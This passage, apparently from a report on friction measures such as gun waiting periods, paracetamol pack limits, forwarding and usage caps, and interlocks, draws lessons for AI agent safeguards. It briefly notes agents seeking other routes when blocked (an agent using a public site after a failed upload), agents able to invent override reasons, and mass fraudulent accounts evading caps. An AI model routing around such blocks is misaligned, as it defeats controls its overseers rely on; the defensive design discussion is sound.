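Every estimate for gun suicides has the sign that a cooling-off effect would produce, but the last three rows call for caution. There is no obvious reason why ending a waiting period for guns would increase suicides by other methods. If the wait had been causing people to switch methods, its repeal should have reduced those suicides. Instead, they rose by almost three times as much as gun suicides, which suggests that suicides were rising in the repealing states for other reasons. Hadah and colleagues acknowledge the puzzle and suggest, among other explanations, that adoptions and repeals happened in different states and periods.

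Their subgroup results are also hard to reconcile with the overall one. They report a fall of 14.4 deaths per 100,000 among white people, who are most of the population, but only 0.92 in the population as a whole. Their estimate of 3,000 deaths prevented a year appears to apply the 0.92 figure to everyone in the country, including people in states with no wait. Edwards and colleagues estimated that 600 lives a year could be saved if the 32 states then without a delay adopted one.

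Wisconsin's handgun suicide rate was already rising before the repeal, and was often higher than in any of the eight states available for comparison. Powell therefore built a weighted comparison for every state at once, including states for which Wisconsin was part of the comparison. The direct comparison for Wisconsin contributes only a tenth of his final estimate. The result is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.046), so the 30% figure is very uncertain.

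Arnold and Priestley's most useful finding is that waiting periods had their largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state that had no wait. People driving across the border to buy a gun would produce that pattern, whereas a statewide recession or a new mental-health programme wouldn't obviously do so. The finding supports the claim that the delay itself matters, and shows how quickly the benefit shrinks when there is an alternative nearby. Hadah and colleagues found that longer waits went with larger reductions, which is also consistent with the delay mattering, but this result has the same problems as their other estimates.

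Two more studies from 2026 differ on waiting periods. Goh and colleagues found firearm suicide rates 13% lower in states with waiting periods, according to Psychiatric News' *Requiring Handgun Permits, Waiting Periods, and Licenses for Concealed Carry*. Such comparisons can mislead, because states with strict gun laws also tend to have fewer guns, as *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* points out. *State Gun Laws and County-Level Firearm-Related Suicide Rates* (De Sousa Lima Azevedo and Siegel, 2026) followed 637 counties from 2000 to 2023 and tested eight laws. It lists five that were associated with lower rates, and waiting periods aren't among them. That omission doesn't show that waiting periods have no effect, but it is a reason not to rely on the larger figures.

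Requiring gun buyers to wait a few days probably reduces gun suicides by a few percent, and all suicides by less. The wait affects only people who would have bought a gun during the crisis, because someone who already has one at home doesn't have to wait. Among the people it does affect, it could prevent much more than a few percent of suicides.

### What carries over to AI

The nearest equivalent in AI is a harmful act that someone only briefly wants to commit. An employee who has just been fired might tell an agent to delete a shared project or send an abusive message to every client. Doing this by hand would take about an hour, and their anger might fade before they finished. An agent can do it in a minute, so a delay before large deletions or mass messages would restore some of the time for their anger to fade.

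How well a delay works will depend on how easily the user can go elsewhere. The gun buyer near a state border had to drive to another state, while a chatbot user may already have a competing service open in another tab. A delay is therefore more promising where the tool controls something the user can't easily get another way, such as a company's database, than where it only produces text that other tools would also produce.

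The evidence on barriers and waiting periods applies only partly to chatbot conversations during a suicidal crisis, even though these look like the closest match. Barriers and waiting periods obstruct physical access to a means, whereas a chatbot can only withhold dangerous information, and the person may already have the means. A barrier also leaves people free to talk to a friend or a doctor, but locking a distressed user out of a conversation might cut off the only contact they have at that moment. The case for delay in *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* assumes that help can reach the person while the crisis lasts. By that reasoning, a chatbot should refuse the dangerous request, keep talking, and try to connect the person with someone who can help. A developer can't estimate from the bridge and gun studies how many lives this would save.

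The evidence is much harder to extend to people who plan to harm others. Luca and colleagues found 17% fewer gun homicides with waiting periods and no significant change in other homicides. Edwards and colleagues, looking at many of the same laws over a shorter period, found no effect on homicide. Even if the 17% is right, Luca and colleagues explain it by saying that anger passes, which doesn't cover planned killings. On the role of anger, they cite research in which domestic violence rose by 10% after the local football team lost a game it was expected to win.

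Clarke and Mayhew applied the gas case to crime, arguing that if blocking an opportunity can prevent an act as deeply motivated as suicide, it should prevent many crimes too. But a wish can be intense without lasting long. A person in crisis may want to die more than a fraudster wants money, yet the fraudster will still want money next month. Preferences about method also differ. Clarke and Mayhew describe suicide as something people choose when they have a means that is "neither too difficult nor repugnant", which is why closing off one means can be enough. A fraudster is unlikely to find one AI model more repugnant than another, so closing off one model may only lead them to use a different one.

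The rough values of *s* here, 0.12 for British gas and 0.4 for barriers, are thus most relevant to the opportunistic group in the earlier worked example, where the assumed value was 0.2. If *s* were 0.4, friction would avert 150 units of harm in that group instead of 200. These values give no reason to lower the 0.8 assumed for determined actors.

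## Limits on quantity: medicine packs, message forwarding and AI usage caps

A quantity limit doesn't affect people who want no more than it allows. If a shop or website allows *q* units at a time, someone who wants a larger amount *Q* has to act *Q*/*q* times, rounded up, and each repetition takes another trip, another account or another wait. For example, if an email provider allows 500 messages a day, a person who writes 40 a day is unaffected, but a person who wants to send a million needs 2,000 days with one account, or 20 days with 100 accounts.

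A quantity limit is asymmetric friction only where harmful use requires a larger quantity than legitimate use. The limit also has to apply to the right unit. A limit on each sale doesn't stop a customer from buying twice, and a limit on each customer works only if somebody tracks purchases. In the harm formula, a limit raises *d* if people give up rather than repeat the act, and lowers *h* if they go ahead with less.

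### Britain's limit on paracetamol packs

Paracetamol, known in the United States as acetaminophen, is a common painkiller that can fatally damage the liver in an overdose. People who survived overdoses often told researchers that they had acted on impulse and used tablets they already had at home. The British government therefore tried to reduce the amount that households kept.

*The Medicines (Sale or Supply) (Miscellaneous Provisions) Amendment (No. 2) Regulations 1997* cut the size of paracetamol packs sold in shops other than pharmacies by about a third from 16 September 1998. *The Prescription Only Medicines (Human Use) Amendment Order 1997* let pharmacies sell packs twice that size, with a much higher limit on the total in any one sale without a prescription. The government also agreed with manufacturers and retailers that shops would sell no more than two of the smaller packs at a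 time. This two-pack limit is still voluntary, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *MHRA is ‘exploring legislative actions’ to restrict paracetamol sales, says health minister* (2026), although many retailers' tills now block the sale of a third pack.

The MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, says in its guidance to retailers that restricting these medicines reduces deaths and hospital admissions. Researchers have disagreed for two decades about whether it reduces deaths.

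The best-known estimate comes from Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2013), in *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths*. They found 43% fewer paracetamol suicides in England and Wales than expected from the earlier trend, or 765 fewer deaths over 11¼ years. Using the same national records, Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, had also found a sharp fall in paracetamol deaths, but "little evidence" that it was greater than the fall in deaths from other drugs.

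| | Hawton and colleagues | Morgan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1993–2009, by quarter | 1993–2004, by year |
| Deaths counted | Suicides and deaths of undetermined intent, with paracetamol the only drug | Every death where the certificate mentioned paracetamol, with or without other drugs |
| Compared with | The earlier trend in paracetamol deaths | Deaths from other drugs and other methods |

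### How one set of records supports two readings

Buckley and Gunnell (2007) note in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* that deaths in Morgan and colleagues' data averaged 212 a year in the six years before 1999 and 154 a year in the six years starting in 1999. That is a fall of 27%. Nobody disputes that deaths fell, but there is disagreement over how many people would have died without the law.

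Hawton and colleagues estimated the law's effect by fitting a straight line to deaths in the 23 quarters before it and extending that line over the 45 quarters after it. Deaths after the law averaged 17 a quarter below the line, a fall of 43%. But the line was rising, and they extended it over a period almost twice as long as the one they had fitted it to. When they assumed no further rise, the estimated fall was 35%.

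Morgan and colleagues asked whether paracetamol deaths fell more than other deaths did. For each year they divided the death rate for a comparison group, such as people who had taken antidepressants, by the rate for paracetamol. Suppose the two rates are 10 and 8 per million before the law, a ratio of 1.25. If both fall by a quarter, to 7.5 and 6, the ratio is still 1.25 and shows no separate effect of the law. If only the paracetamol rate falls to 6, the ratio rises to 1.67. Morgan and colleagues tested whether the ratio jumped in 1999, using four comparison groups, and Buckley and Gunnell objected to all four.

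| Comparison group | Did paracetamol deaths drop more in 1999? | Buckley and Gunnell's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | No (*p* = 0.78) | The same law limited aspirin packs |
| Antidepressants | No clear difference (*p* = 0.11) | Doctors were moving to antidepressants that are less toxic in overdose |
| Medicines that combine paracetamol with another drug | Yes (*p* = 0.01), but the other deaths fell faster afterwards | Some of these people had probably taken ordinary paracetamol too |
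| Suicides by methods other than drugs | Yes (*p* = 0.03) | Catalytic converters in cars were reducing deaths from carbon monoxide |

The aspirin result isn't evidence against the law, because a law that worked should have reduced both aspirin and paracetamol deaths. In two of the other three comparisons, paracetamol deaths did drop more sharply. The main evidence for doubt is therefore the comparison with antidepressants. Prescribing habits change gradually, so they explain a long decline better than a sudden drop in one year. Morgan and colleagues found it striking that deaths from such different drugs moved together, but they had only six annual figures before the law and six after it, and a *p*-value of 0.11 from so few points is weak evidence either way. Buckley and Gunnell point out that failing to rule out chance does not prove that the law had no effect.

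The timing is also ambiguous. The paracetamol death rate peaked in 1997, the year before the law took effect. Manufacturers had started changing their packs in January 1998, and when Hawton and colleagues used that month as the starting point, they still found a decline in deaths but no sudden drop. Either a gradual change in packs or a general decline in drug poisoning unrelated to packs would produce a gradual fall in deaths.

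Hawton and colleagues found that suicides involving other drugs also fell, to 25% below their own earlier trend. Adjusting for this barely changed their estimate for paracetamol, but the adjustment relies on how closely the two death counts had moved together from quarter to quarter. A cruder method is to assume that paracetamol deaths would have fallen by the same 25% without the law. They were at 57% of the projected level, and 0.57/0.75 is 0.76, so the law would account for a fall of 24%.

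The law therefore probably did reduce paracetamol suicides, by roughly a quarter to two-fifths, though the data don't exclude a much smaller effect. *Pack size and paracetamol overdose* (2014), a commentary on the research up to then, describes the effects as small. There is little sign that people switched to other methods. Lim and colleagues estimate that the rate of suicide by all other methods after the law was 0.98 times the earlier rate (confidence interval 0.94 to 1.02). They also report on a 1967 Australian rule that cut the amount of barbiturates a patient could get on one prescription to a sixth of what it had been. Drug-related suicides fell by 28% in four years, while the rate for other methods stayed the same.

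### Smaller overdoses, and tablets already at home

The pack limit seems to have worked mainly by making overdoses less dangerous. The main hospital in Oxford saw an average of 567 patients a year with non-fatal paracetamol overdoses before the law and 602 afterwards, but the overdoses became smaller. In *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research*, Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith (2013) call this reduction in size perhaps the most convincing evidence that the law helped. The number of overdoses may have fallen in other places. In a review that Steeg and colleagues summarise, hospital admissions for self-poisoning fell by 11–31% in five of six studies, most of which followed patients for only a year or two.

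Gunnell and colleagues also interviewed 60 people who had taken larger overdoses. Half had acted within an hour of first thinking about it, and 32 already had tablets at home. Of the 58 who answered, 52 thought they would still have taken an overdose if packs had been smaller. The law could still reduce harm, because a smaller overdose is easier to survive. The printed warning on the pack had much less effect. Of the 29 people who had noticed it, 23 said it made no difference to their decision, and a few said it had strengthened their resolve.

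Brand, Bale and colleagues (2024), in *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England*, asked 127 patients at the same hospital where their tablets had come from:

- 77% used only tablets that were already at home
- 17% bought tablets for the purpose
- 6% did both

People who had bought tablets scored higher on a scale of suicidal intent and took about twice as many as those who used tablets already at home. Doctors gave the antidote to 71% of the buyers and 43% of the others. The patients were mostly teenagers and young adults, and stockpiling during the pandemic may have increased the share who used tablets already at home.

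Most of these patients took tablets that were already at home, so the limit could only have worked weeks earlier, when someone in the household bought them for headaches. Unlike a prompt or a warning, a pack limit has the advantage that it doesn't need to reach people during the crisis, but a household that buys a pack every week soon builds up a stock. The limit directly restricts people who buy tablets during the crisis, but they have the strongest intent, and some visit more than one shop.

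Shops don't always follow the voluntary guidance. When researchers sent secret shoppers to 62 British outlets other than pharmacies, 58% sold them more than the guidance recommends, but only 5% were willing to exceed the legal maximum (*Non-pharmacy retailers ignore selling guidelines for paracetamol and aspirin, study shows*, The Pharmaceutical Journal, 2016). Buckley and Gunnell suggest that the benefit was modest because enforcement was weak, and that the idea of limiting quantities may be sound.

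### Smaller packs in Ireland, no effect in Scotland

Ireland introduced its own limit in 2001, with packs a quarter smaller than Britain's. According to the Irish regulator's *Suicide prevention awareness*, shops other than pharmacies may legally sell only one pack per transaction, and staff should not get round this by ringing up a second sale.

Paracetamol packs are smaller in Ireland than in England, but the typical overdose was about the same size in both countries. In *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol in the United Kingdom*, Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2011) compared 3,509 overdoses in Ireland with 4,858 at six English hospitals. They attribute the similarity to people in Ireland using more packs, an average of 2.63 against 2.07 in England.

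That figure adds less than it seems to, because the researchers calculated the number of packs instead of counting them. They divided the number of tablets by each country's pack size and rounded up, so equal overdoses automatically come out as more packs where packs are smaller. The study does show that a further cut of a quarter in pack size made no detectable difference to the typical overdose. Pack size still had some influence, since unusually many people in both countries took exactly one or more whole packs.

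Ireland's shops may also have ignored the rules more often. After the law took effect, researchers in Dublin bought more than the limit in half of the pharmacies and most of the other shops they visited. Many patients in Ireland pay a fee at emergency departments, so people with small overdoses may have stayed away. That would make the typical Irish overdose look larger than it was.

Scotland had the same law as England and Wales, but the outcome was worse. Bateman and Gorman, in *Legislation Restricting Paracetamol Sales and Patterns of Self-Harm and Death*, concluded that the law had not reduced deaths or paracetamol's share of overdoses, and that both appeared to have risen. Most Scottish deaths involving paracetamol came from co-proxamol, a prescription painkiller that combined it with a more toxic drug and wasn't covered by the pack limit. There were so few deaths from paracetamol alone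 that a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed, but the Scottish figures don't support the 43% estimate either. Ali, Radley and De Paoli (2025), in *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses*, counted about 5,800 Scottish hospital admissions a year between 2010 and 2021.

Australia reduced its paracetamol pack sizes in February 2025. The change will eventually provide another test of whether smaller packs reduce harm, but according to *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, it is too early for a full evaluation.

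### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

In 2018, after rumours on WhatsApp had contributed to mob killings in India, the company cut the number of chats a user could forward a message to at once from about 250 to 20 in most countries and five in India. It made five the limit worldwide in January 2019. In April 2020 it limited forwarding to one chat at a time for messages that had already passed through a chain of five or more forwards.

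A chat could be a group of up to 256 people, so one forward to five full groups still reached 1,275 others. Users could also forward the message again as often as they liked. The limit added a few taps for each batch, and sharing a photograph with family stayed as easy as before.

WhatsApp reported that forwarding fell by 25% worldwide after the limit of five, and that highly forwarded messages fell by 70% after the 2020 rule. These are the company's own before-and-after figures. They count forwards of every kind, including jokes and prayers, and don't measure how many people believed a false rumour or acted on one. They also leave out text that people copied into a new message, which removes the forwarding label, or sent through another app.

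Even a modest reduction in forwarding can matter because it applies at every step of a chain. If each person who forwards a rumour causes an average of 1.2 others to forward it, the rumour keeps growing. A 25% reduction lowers that average to 0.9, and the rumour dies out. If the average starts at 2, the same reduction lowers it to 1.5, and the rumour still grows, but more slowly. By the tenth round there are 58 new forwarders instead of 1,024.

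In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019), de Freitas Melo and colleagues simulated how messages spread through networks based on public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. They found that forwarding limits delayed the spread considerably but couldn't stop highly viral content. A delay can still help if it gives fact-checkers or the police time to respond.

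### Why a limit per person doesn't limit the total

The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month from 1 October 2026. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and the volunteers who screen them were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) that submissions rose to 42,152 in October, a record at the time.

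A limit on papers per person removes only what each person submits beyond it and doesn't restrict how many people submit. In a hypothetical month, 30,000 people submit one paper each, 3,000 submit two and 1,000 submit five, for a total of 41,000 papers. A limit of two removes three papers from each of the 1,000 heaviest users, which leaves 38,000. If each group then grows by 10%, the total rises to 41,800, higher than before the limit.

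AI will probably increase *N*, because it helps people who would otherwise have written no paper as well as those who write many. Blocked papers can also still be submitted, either by the same person the next month or by a co-author.

The October figure doesn't prove that the limit failed. Doubling in two years means average growth of about 3% a month, and at that rate the total would have reached roughly 41,500 in October without any change in the rules. The actual rise from September was 4.4%, but one month is too short to tell what it would have been without the limit. The limit could also have helped arXiv even while the total rose. If a few people had been sending in dozens of thin papers each, stopping them would spare the moderators some of their worst work and divide their time more fairly among submitters. We can't tell from either figure whether that happened.

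A server can protect its moderators from overload by limiting total submissions, for instance by accepting a fixed number of papers a day and making the rest wait. But careful authors then wait behind careless ones, so the friction no longer falls more heavily on careless authors.

### Usage caps on AI services

AI companies usually cap how much a subscriber can use in a few hours or a week. Programmers who connect their own software to a model face limits on requests per minute and often on monthly spending. Companies set these limits mainly to share out scarce computing power and control costs. When Anthropic announced weekly limits for subscribers in 2025, it mentioned people who ran Claude Code around the clock and some who shared accounts or resold access.

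AI usage caps measure computing, which is a poor guide to danger. A short answer to a dangerous question uses very little computing, while an engineer repairing a large program may reach the weekly limit within a few days. For harm that takes only a few exchanges, a usage cap burdens legitimate users more than harmful ones.

Caps are better suited to harm done in bulk. If a service allowed 100 personalised phishing emails a day per account, a sender would need 78 days with one account to reach the 7,741 people in Czybik and colleagues' study, or one day with 78 accounts.

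The cap's effect then depends on the price of an account. Suppose a new account costs $5, including a phone number to verify it, and sends 1,000 emails before the company closes it. That adds half a cent to the cost of each email. Ordinary spam would lose money at that price, since the Storm campaign earned less than a thousandth of a cent per message. Personalised phishing could absorb the increase, because each email already cost up to three cents and another half-cent adds only a sixth to that. Checks that make accounts expensive, such as requiring a payment card or proof of identity, therefore matter as much as the cap itself.

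Well-funded organisations can afford accounts in bulk. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, to train their own models on the answers. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary subscriber might reach in a few months. No single account stands out, so a company has to look for accounts that behave alike or pay from the same source.

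Using several suppliers weakens caps further. Someone with subscriptions to three services has three allowances, and each company sees only the activity on its own service. Czybik and colleagues ran their system on their own hardware, so no company's cap applied.

Caps work better against mistakes than against deliberate misuse, because a user whose agent has gone wrong has no reason to open a second account to keep it running. The cap should limit the risky action rather than the computing used. Suppose a faulty instruction tells an agent to email all 5,000 of a firm's clients. If the agent has to stop after 50 emails in an hour, the message reaches only 50 clients. A weekly computing allowance might let it email all of them, because short emails use little computing.

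## Interlocks that stop a machine until a condition is met

An interlock checks a condition and blocks the action if it isn't met, whether or not the user is paying attention. For example, a car with an alcohol interlock won't start until the driver gives a breath sample with little or no alcohol in it. A confirmation prompt works only if the user reads it and thinks about it, and even a re-entry step, such as making a doctor retype a patient's identity before ordering a drug, depends on the doctor looking at what they type.

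Software can also test a fact and then show a prompt, so much depends on what happens after the test. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) studied 1,963 clinicians whose ordering software detected when they combined the blood thinner warfarin with a common type of painkiller. One group saw the usual alert, which they could ignore. The other group had to respond to the alert before going on. Clinicians dropped the order after 28% of the alerts they could ignore and 25% of those they had to answer, so requiring a response had no detectable benefit. The same team also tested an alert that blocked the order, with very different results.

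### Alcohol interlocks in cars

Many American states require convicted drink-drivers to fit an interlock. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention programmes, the device usually stops the engine from starting if the driver's blood alcohol is above 0.02 grams per decilitre, a quarter of the usual legal limit. The driver must give another breath sample every 20 to 30 minutes during the journey, in case they have been drinking since setting off or had somebody else start the car. A failed retest sets off the horn and flashing lights until the driver switches off the engine. The device records every result, and a technician inspects it every 30 to 60 days.

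Some early prototypes measured reaction time instead of alcohol. Elder, Voas and colleagues (2011) explain in *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* that these devices produced many false alarms because people's performance varies so much. Breath alcohol is a more direct measure of intoxication.

Elder and colleagues reviewed 15 studies, most of which compared drivers who had an interlock with drivers whose licences were suspended.

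| Evidence | Re-arrests while fitted | Re-arrests after removal |
|---|---|---|
| One randomised trial | 64% lower | 33% higher |
| Other studies in an earlier review (median) | 75% lower | 7% lower |
| New Mexico, repeat offenders | 65% lower | 9% lower |
| New Mexico, first-time offenders | 61% lower | 18% lower |

The differences after removal in the trial and in New Mexico were all small enough to be due to chance. One exception, cited in a document from the North Carolina General Assembly, is a randomised study that found 36% less reoffending in the two years after removal. In general, though, the device prevents drunk driving while it is in the car but doesn't change the driver's habits.

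People who fit an interlock tend to be older and richer than those who don't, which could explain part of the difference in re-arrests while the device is fitted. But the randomised trial found a similar effect, and re-arrests among interlock users rose again once the devices came off, which a difference in age or income can't explain. The trial probably understates the effect of having a device installed, because it counted everyone assigned to the interlock programme and only 64% had one.

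The main weakness is low participation, with a median rate of 13% in the studies. Many offenders prefer to have their licence suspended, because they have already driven without one and accept the risk of getting caught. Others claim to have no car. If 13% of offenders fit a device that reduces their re-arrests by 75%, re-arrests among all offenders fall by only about 10%. When the alternative was electronically monitored house arrest, about two-thirds chose the interlock, and at that rate re-arrests would fall by 50%. Both calculations assume that participants would otherwise have reoffended as often as other offenders.

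A suspended licence is a ban on driving, so these studies also compare an interlock with a ban. More than half of drivers with suspended licences continue to drive, but they seem to drive less than they would with an interlock. In Quebec, first-time offenders with interlocks had 3.6 times the crash rate of those with suspended licences, for crashes of all kinds, and repeat offenders had 2.2 times the rate. In California, interlock users were 84% more likely to crash than the comparison group, though they crashed about as often as ordinary drivers. The interlock prevented drunk driving better than a ban did, but it let people drive legally when sober, and the extra driving led to more crashes.

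### Laws that require interlocks for all offenders

According to CrimeSolutions, Kaufman and Wiebe (2016) compared changes from 1999 to 2013 in the 18 states that had required interlocks for every convicted drink-driver by 2013 with changes in the other 32. After adjustment, the states with such laws had 4.7 deaths a year per 100,000 people in crashes involving alcohol, 15% fewer than the 5.5 in the other states. However, a check in the ten states with the most complete alcohol tests found no significant difference between crashes that involved alcohol and crashes that didn't. An interlock law should mainly affect crashes that involve alcohol, though ten states may be too few to show this.

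Teoh, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *State alcohol ignition interlock laws and fatal crashes*, used a better comparison. They compared the number of impaired drivers in fatal crashes with the number of drivers in fatal crashes where nobody was impaired, in the same state and quarter. This helps account for safer cars, changes in speed limits and changes in how much people drive. From 2001 to 2019, laws covering all offenders were associated with 26% fewer impaired drivers in fatal crashes than no law. The figure was 9% for laws covering only repeat offenders and 20% for laws that also covered first-time offenders with very high blood alcohol. Teoh and colleagues also cite an estimate by McGinty and others of a 7% fall in fatal crashes involving an impaired driver.

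The 26% is more than the devices could plausibly achieve on their own. Elder and colleagues report that 35–40% of the drinking drivers who die in crashes have an earlier conviction or arrest for drunk driving. *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* puts the installation rate in 2013 at 20% of offenders. If 40% of impaired drivers in fatal crashes are earlier offenders, 20% of those have an interlock, and it prevents 64% of their drunk driving, the number of impaired drivers falls by

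0.40 × 0.20 × 0.64 = 0.05

or about 5%. To reach 26%, every one of those earlier offenders would need to have a device in the car, yet courts and licensing authorities usually require one for a limited period. Teoh and colleagues suggest that the laws may also deter people who have never been convicted and don't want to pay for an interlock. Some of the difference may instead come from policing, which they couldn't measure. McGinty's 7% is closer to what blocking the ignition could do by itself.

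### Guards on industrial machines

Convicted drivers have an obvious reason to avoid an interlock, but many factory workers defeat interlocks that protect their own hands. The guard is typically a gate or cover with a switch that keeps the machine from running while the guard is open.

The most detailed figures come from DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers. In a study published in 2006, 940 people who worked in or supervised metalworking firms estimated that almost 37% of protective devices were defeated, either permanently or for some tasks. The firms' safety specialists put the figure at just under a third.

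DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a later survey of 839 people from 2020 to 2022. Respondents estimated that guards were defeated on 27.2% of machines, including 10% where they were permanently defeated. A permanently defeated guard is especially dangerous because other workers may think it still works.

The fall from 37% to 27% doesn't necessarily mean the problem has become less common. The earlier figure is a share of devices in metalworking, and the later one is a share of machines across many industries. In wood and metal firms alone, the later estimate was 39.6%. Most respondents to the later survey did believe, though, that defeating had declined over the previous decade. Neither survey counted machines, and the later one recruited people through trade fairs, journals and social media, so it may have attracted people already worried about the subject.

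The reasons are fairly clear. In the 2006 study, 43% of the reasons people gave concerned saving time, working under time pressure or increasing production. Guards that get in the way of the work are also the ones that workers defeat most often, according to the later survey:

| Type of safeguard | Respondents who said workers defeat it frequently or permanently |
|---|---|
| Movable guards, such as interlocked gates | 45.4% |
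| Fixed guards, such as fences | 32.1% |
| Protective devices, such as light barriers and pressure-sensitive mats | 14.9% |

A light barrier stops the machine when somebody reaches into the danger zone, but the worker doesn't have to open and close anything.

In the survey, 63% of respondents named clearing faults as a task that led people to defeat guards, 52% named setting up the machine and 51% named repairs. In these tasks the worker often needs to watch the machine move, or move it precisely, while standing close to it. If the manufacturer hasn't provided a safe mode for that, the guard obstructs the work. Newer equipment doesn't solve the problem by itself. In a statement on the 2006 study, DGUV noted that most of the defeated machines were recently built and carried the mark certifying compliance with European safety rules. More than a fifth of respondents to the later survey had seen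 a manufacturer's own staff defeat a guard.

Half of the respondents were aware of a case in which a superior knew about a defeated guard. In companies that tolerated defeated guards, 36.8% reported an accident caused by one, compared with 17.9% elsewhere. Tolerance may not account for the whole gap, because it was more common in small firms, which may differ in other ways that affect safety. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) gives an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year from defeated guards.

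A technically better interlock can prevent less harm than one that people are willing to leave on. If a device catches 99% of dangerous situations but workers disable it on 27% of machines, it catches only about 72% overall. A device that catches 85% and that nobody disables prevents more harm. DGUV's *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015) recommends guards that don't obstruct the operator, because obstruction gives people a reason to defeat them.

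### A hospital order that would not go through

Patients who take warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. At two hospitals in Philadelphia, pharmacists telephoned any clinician who ordered both. In a trial that began in August 2006, Brian Strom and his colleagues randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians either to this practice or to software that blocked the second order.

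Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, call the block a "nearly hard-stop" alert because clinicians could bypass it in two ways, by phoning the pharmacy or by entering in the alert window that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians used the pneumonia exception for only seven alerts.

The block had a large effect. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions when an alert would have appeared in the other group. The painkiller trial by Strom and colleagues found no such effect from an alert that clinicians only had to answer. The trials used different drugs and comparison groups, so the gap between their results isn't a precise measure of what blocking adds, but it is hard to attribute the whole gap to those differences. The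 block's effect declined after the first three months but lasted until the trial ended.

The trial ended early because the block also stopped treatment that patients needed. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient went without preventive doses of it. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The investigators found no sign that the delays had injured anyone, but the university's ethics board considered them serious enough to stop the trial. The board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from the comparison group.

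These four patients were a substantial share of the 52 whose orders triggered an alert. If clinicians with the block had behaved like the comparison group, they would have dropped the order after about 26 alerts instead of 111, so the block prevented about 85 quick reorders, or 21 for every delayed treatment. Some of those 85 orders may still have gone through more than ten minutes after the alert. The trial didn't measure how many of them would have led to serious bleeding, so we can't tell whether preventing them was worth the delays.

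The software correctly detected that both drugs were on order, but it wrongly treated the combination as always a mistake. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, says that about 300 of its patients a year receive both drugs, and that this is sometimes justified, for instance in people with HIV. The hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call.

Other hospitals have had similar experiences. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* describes a review by Yale researchers. In three of the review's four direct comparisons, blocking alerts worked better than alerts the user could easily override. But some clinicians avoided a note template because it contained a block. At another hospital, researchers suspected that staff were entering false data to stay below the threshold that triggered a block. Two studies reported that users accepted the blocks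 well, and researchers in one of them thought this was probably because the blocks were rare.

### Which AI-assisted actions have a condition to test

An AI agent's actions are often easier to test than a doctor's prescription, because the relevant facts are already in a computer. These examples are extrapolations from cars, factories and hospitals, and the trials above don't show how much harm they would prevent:

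| Action | Condition to test first | What the test would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a database | A backup less than a day old exists and restores correctly | Someone else needs the database to be running now |
| Putting new code into use | This exact version has passed its tests | Faults that the tests don't cover |
| Paying a supplier | The bank account matches the one on file | A fraudster has already changed the file |
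| Sending a document outside the company | The recipient is on an approved list | The document is the wrong one |

Each test would catch a mistake even if the user had stopped reading what the agent was doing. It could also make the action safer. An agent that can't delete a database without a working backup can create the backup first, whereas a user who clicks "yes" on a prompt doesn't reduce the risk.

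There is no comparable test for intent. A request to write a persuasive email to a bank customer may look the same whether it comes from the bank or from a fraudster. Harmless users vary widely in how they word requests, so a program that judges purpose from wording has the same difficulty as the early car devices that measured reaction time. A service can verify that someone works at a particular laboratory, but not what they plan to do.

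False alarms matter more when the dangerous action is rare. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 deletions, ten of which would be disastrous, and an interlock blocks all ten along with 1% of the harmless ones. About 100 of the roughly 110 blocks are then false alarms, which gives users a good reason to look for a way to switch the interlock off. If it blocks only 0.1% of the harmless deletions, about half of the blocks are correct. Safe modes also help. A programmer who deletes test data all day could work in a separate copy of the system where the interlock doesn't apply, much as a machine can have a slow mode for repairs.

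Some blocks will be wrong even when the test is accurate, so users need a quick way to get a legitimate action through. The Philadelphia trial shows that a telephone number isn't always enough. Someone also has to notice when nobody has followed up on an urgent action that was blocked. With AI agents, the override must come from a person, because an agent can quickly write a plausible reason if the software accepts typed ones, as the hospital's did for pneumonia.

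The interlock also has to stay in place and cover the other routes to the same harm, so it is better to put it in the database or payment system than in any one AI tool. The agent shouldn't have permission to change it. Agents may look for another way to finish a task, even though they don't get impatient as machine operators do. The Anthropic agent, for example, turned to a public site when its upload failed.

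A long period without accidents is a poor reason to remove an interlock, since drivers' re-arrests returned to about the usual level once the devices were removed. The record of blocked attempts is a better guide, because drivers whose interlocks often kept them from starting the car were more likely to reoffend after removal. Elder and colleagues suggest keeping the device until a driver has gone several months without a failed test. A company could likewise keep an interlock on an agent's deletions for as long as the agent still tries to delete data that has no backup.

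## Approving an AI agent's action versus doing it by hand

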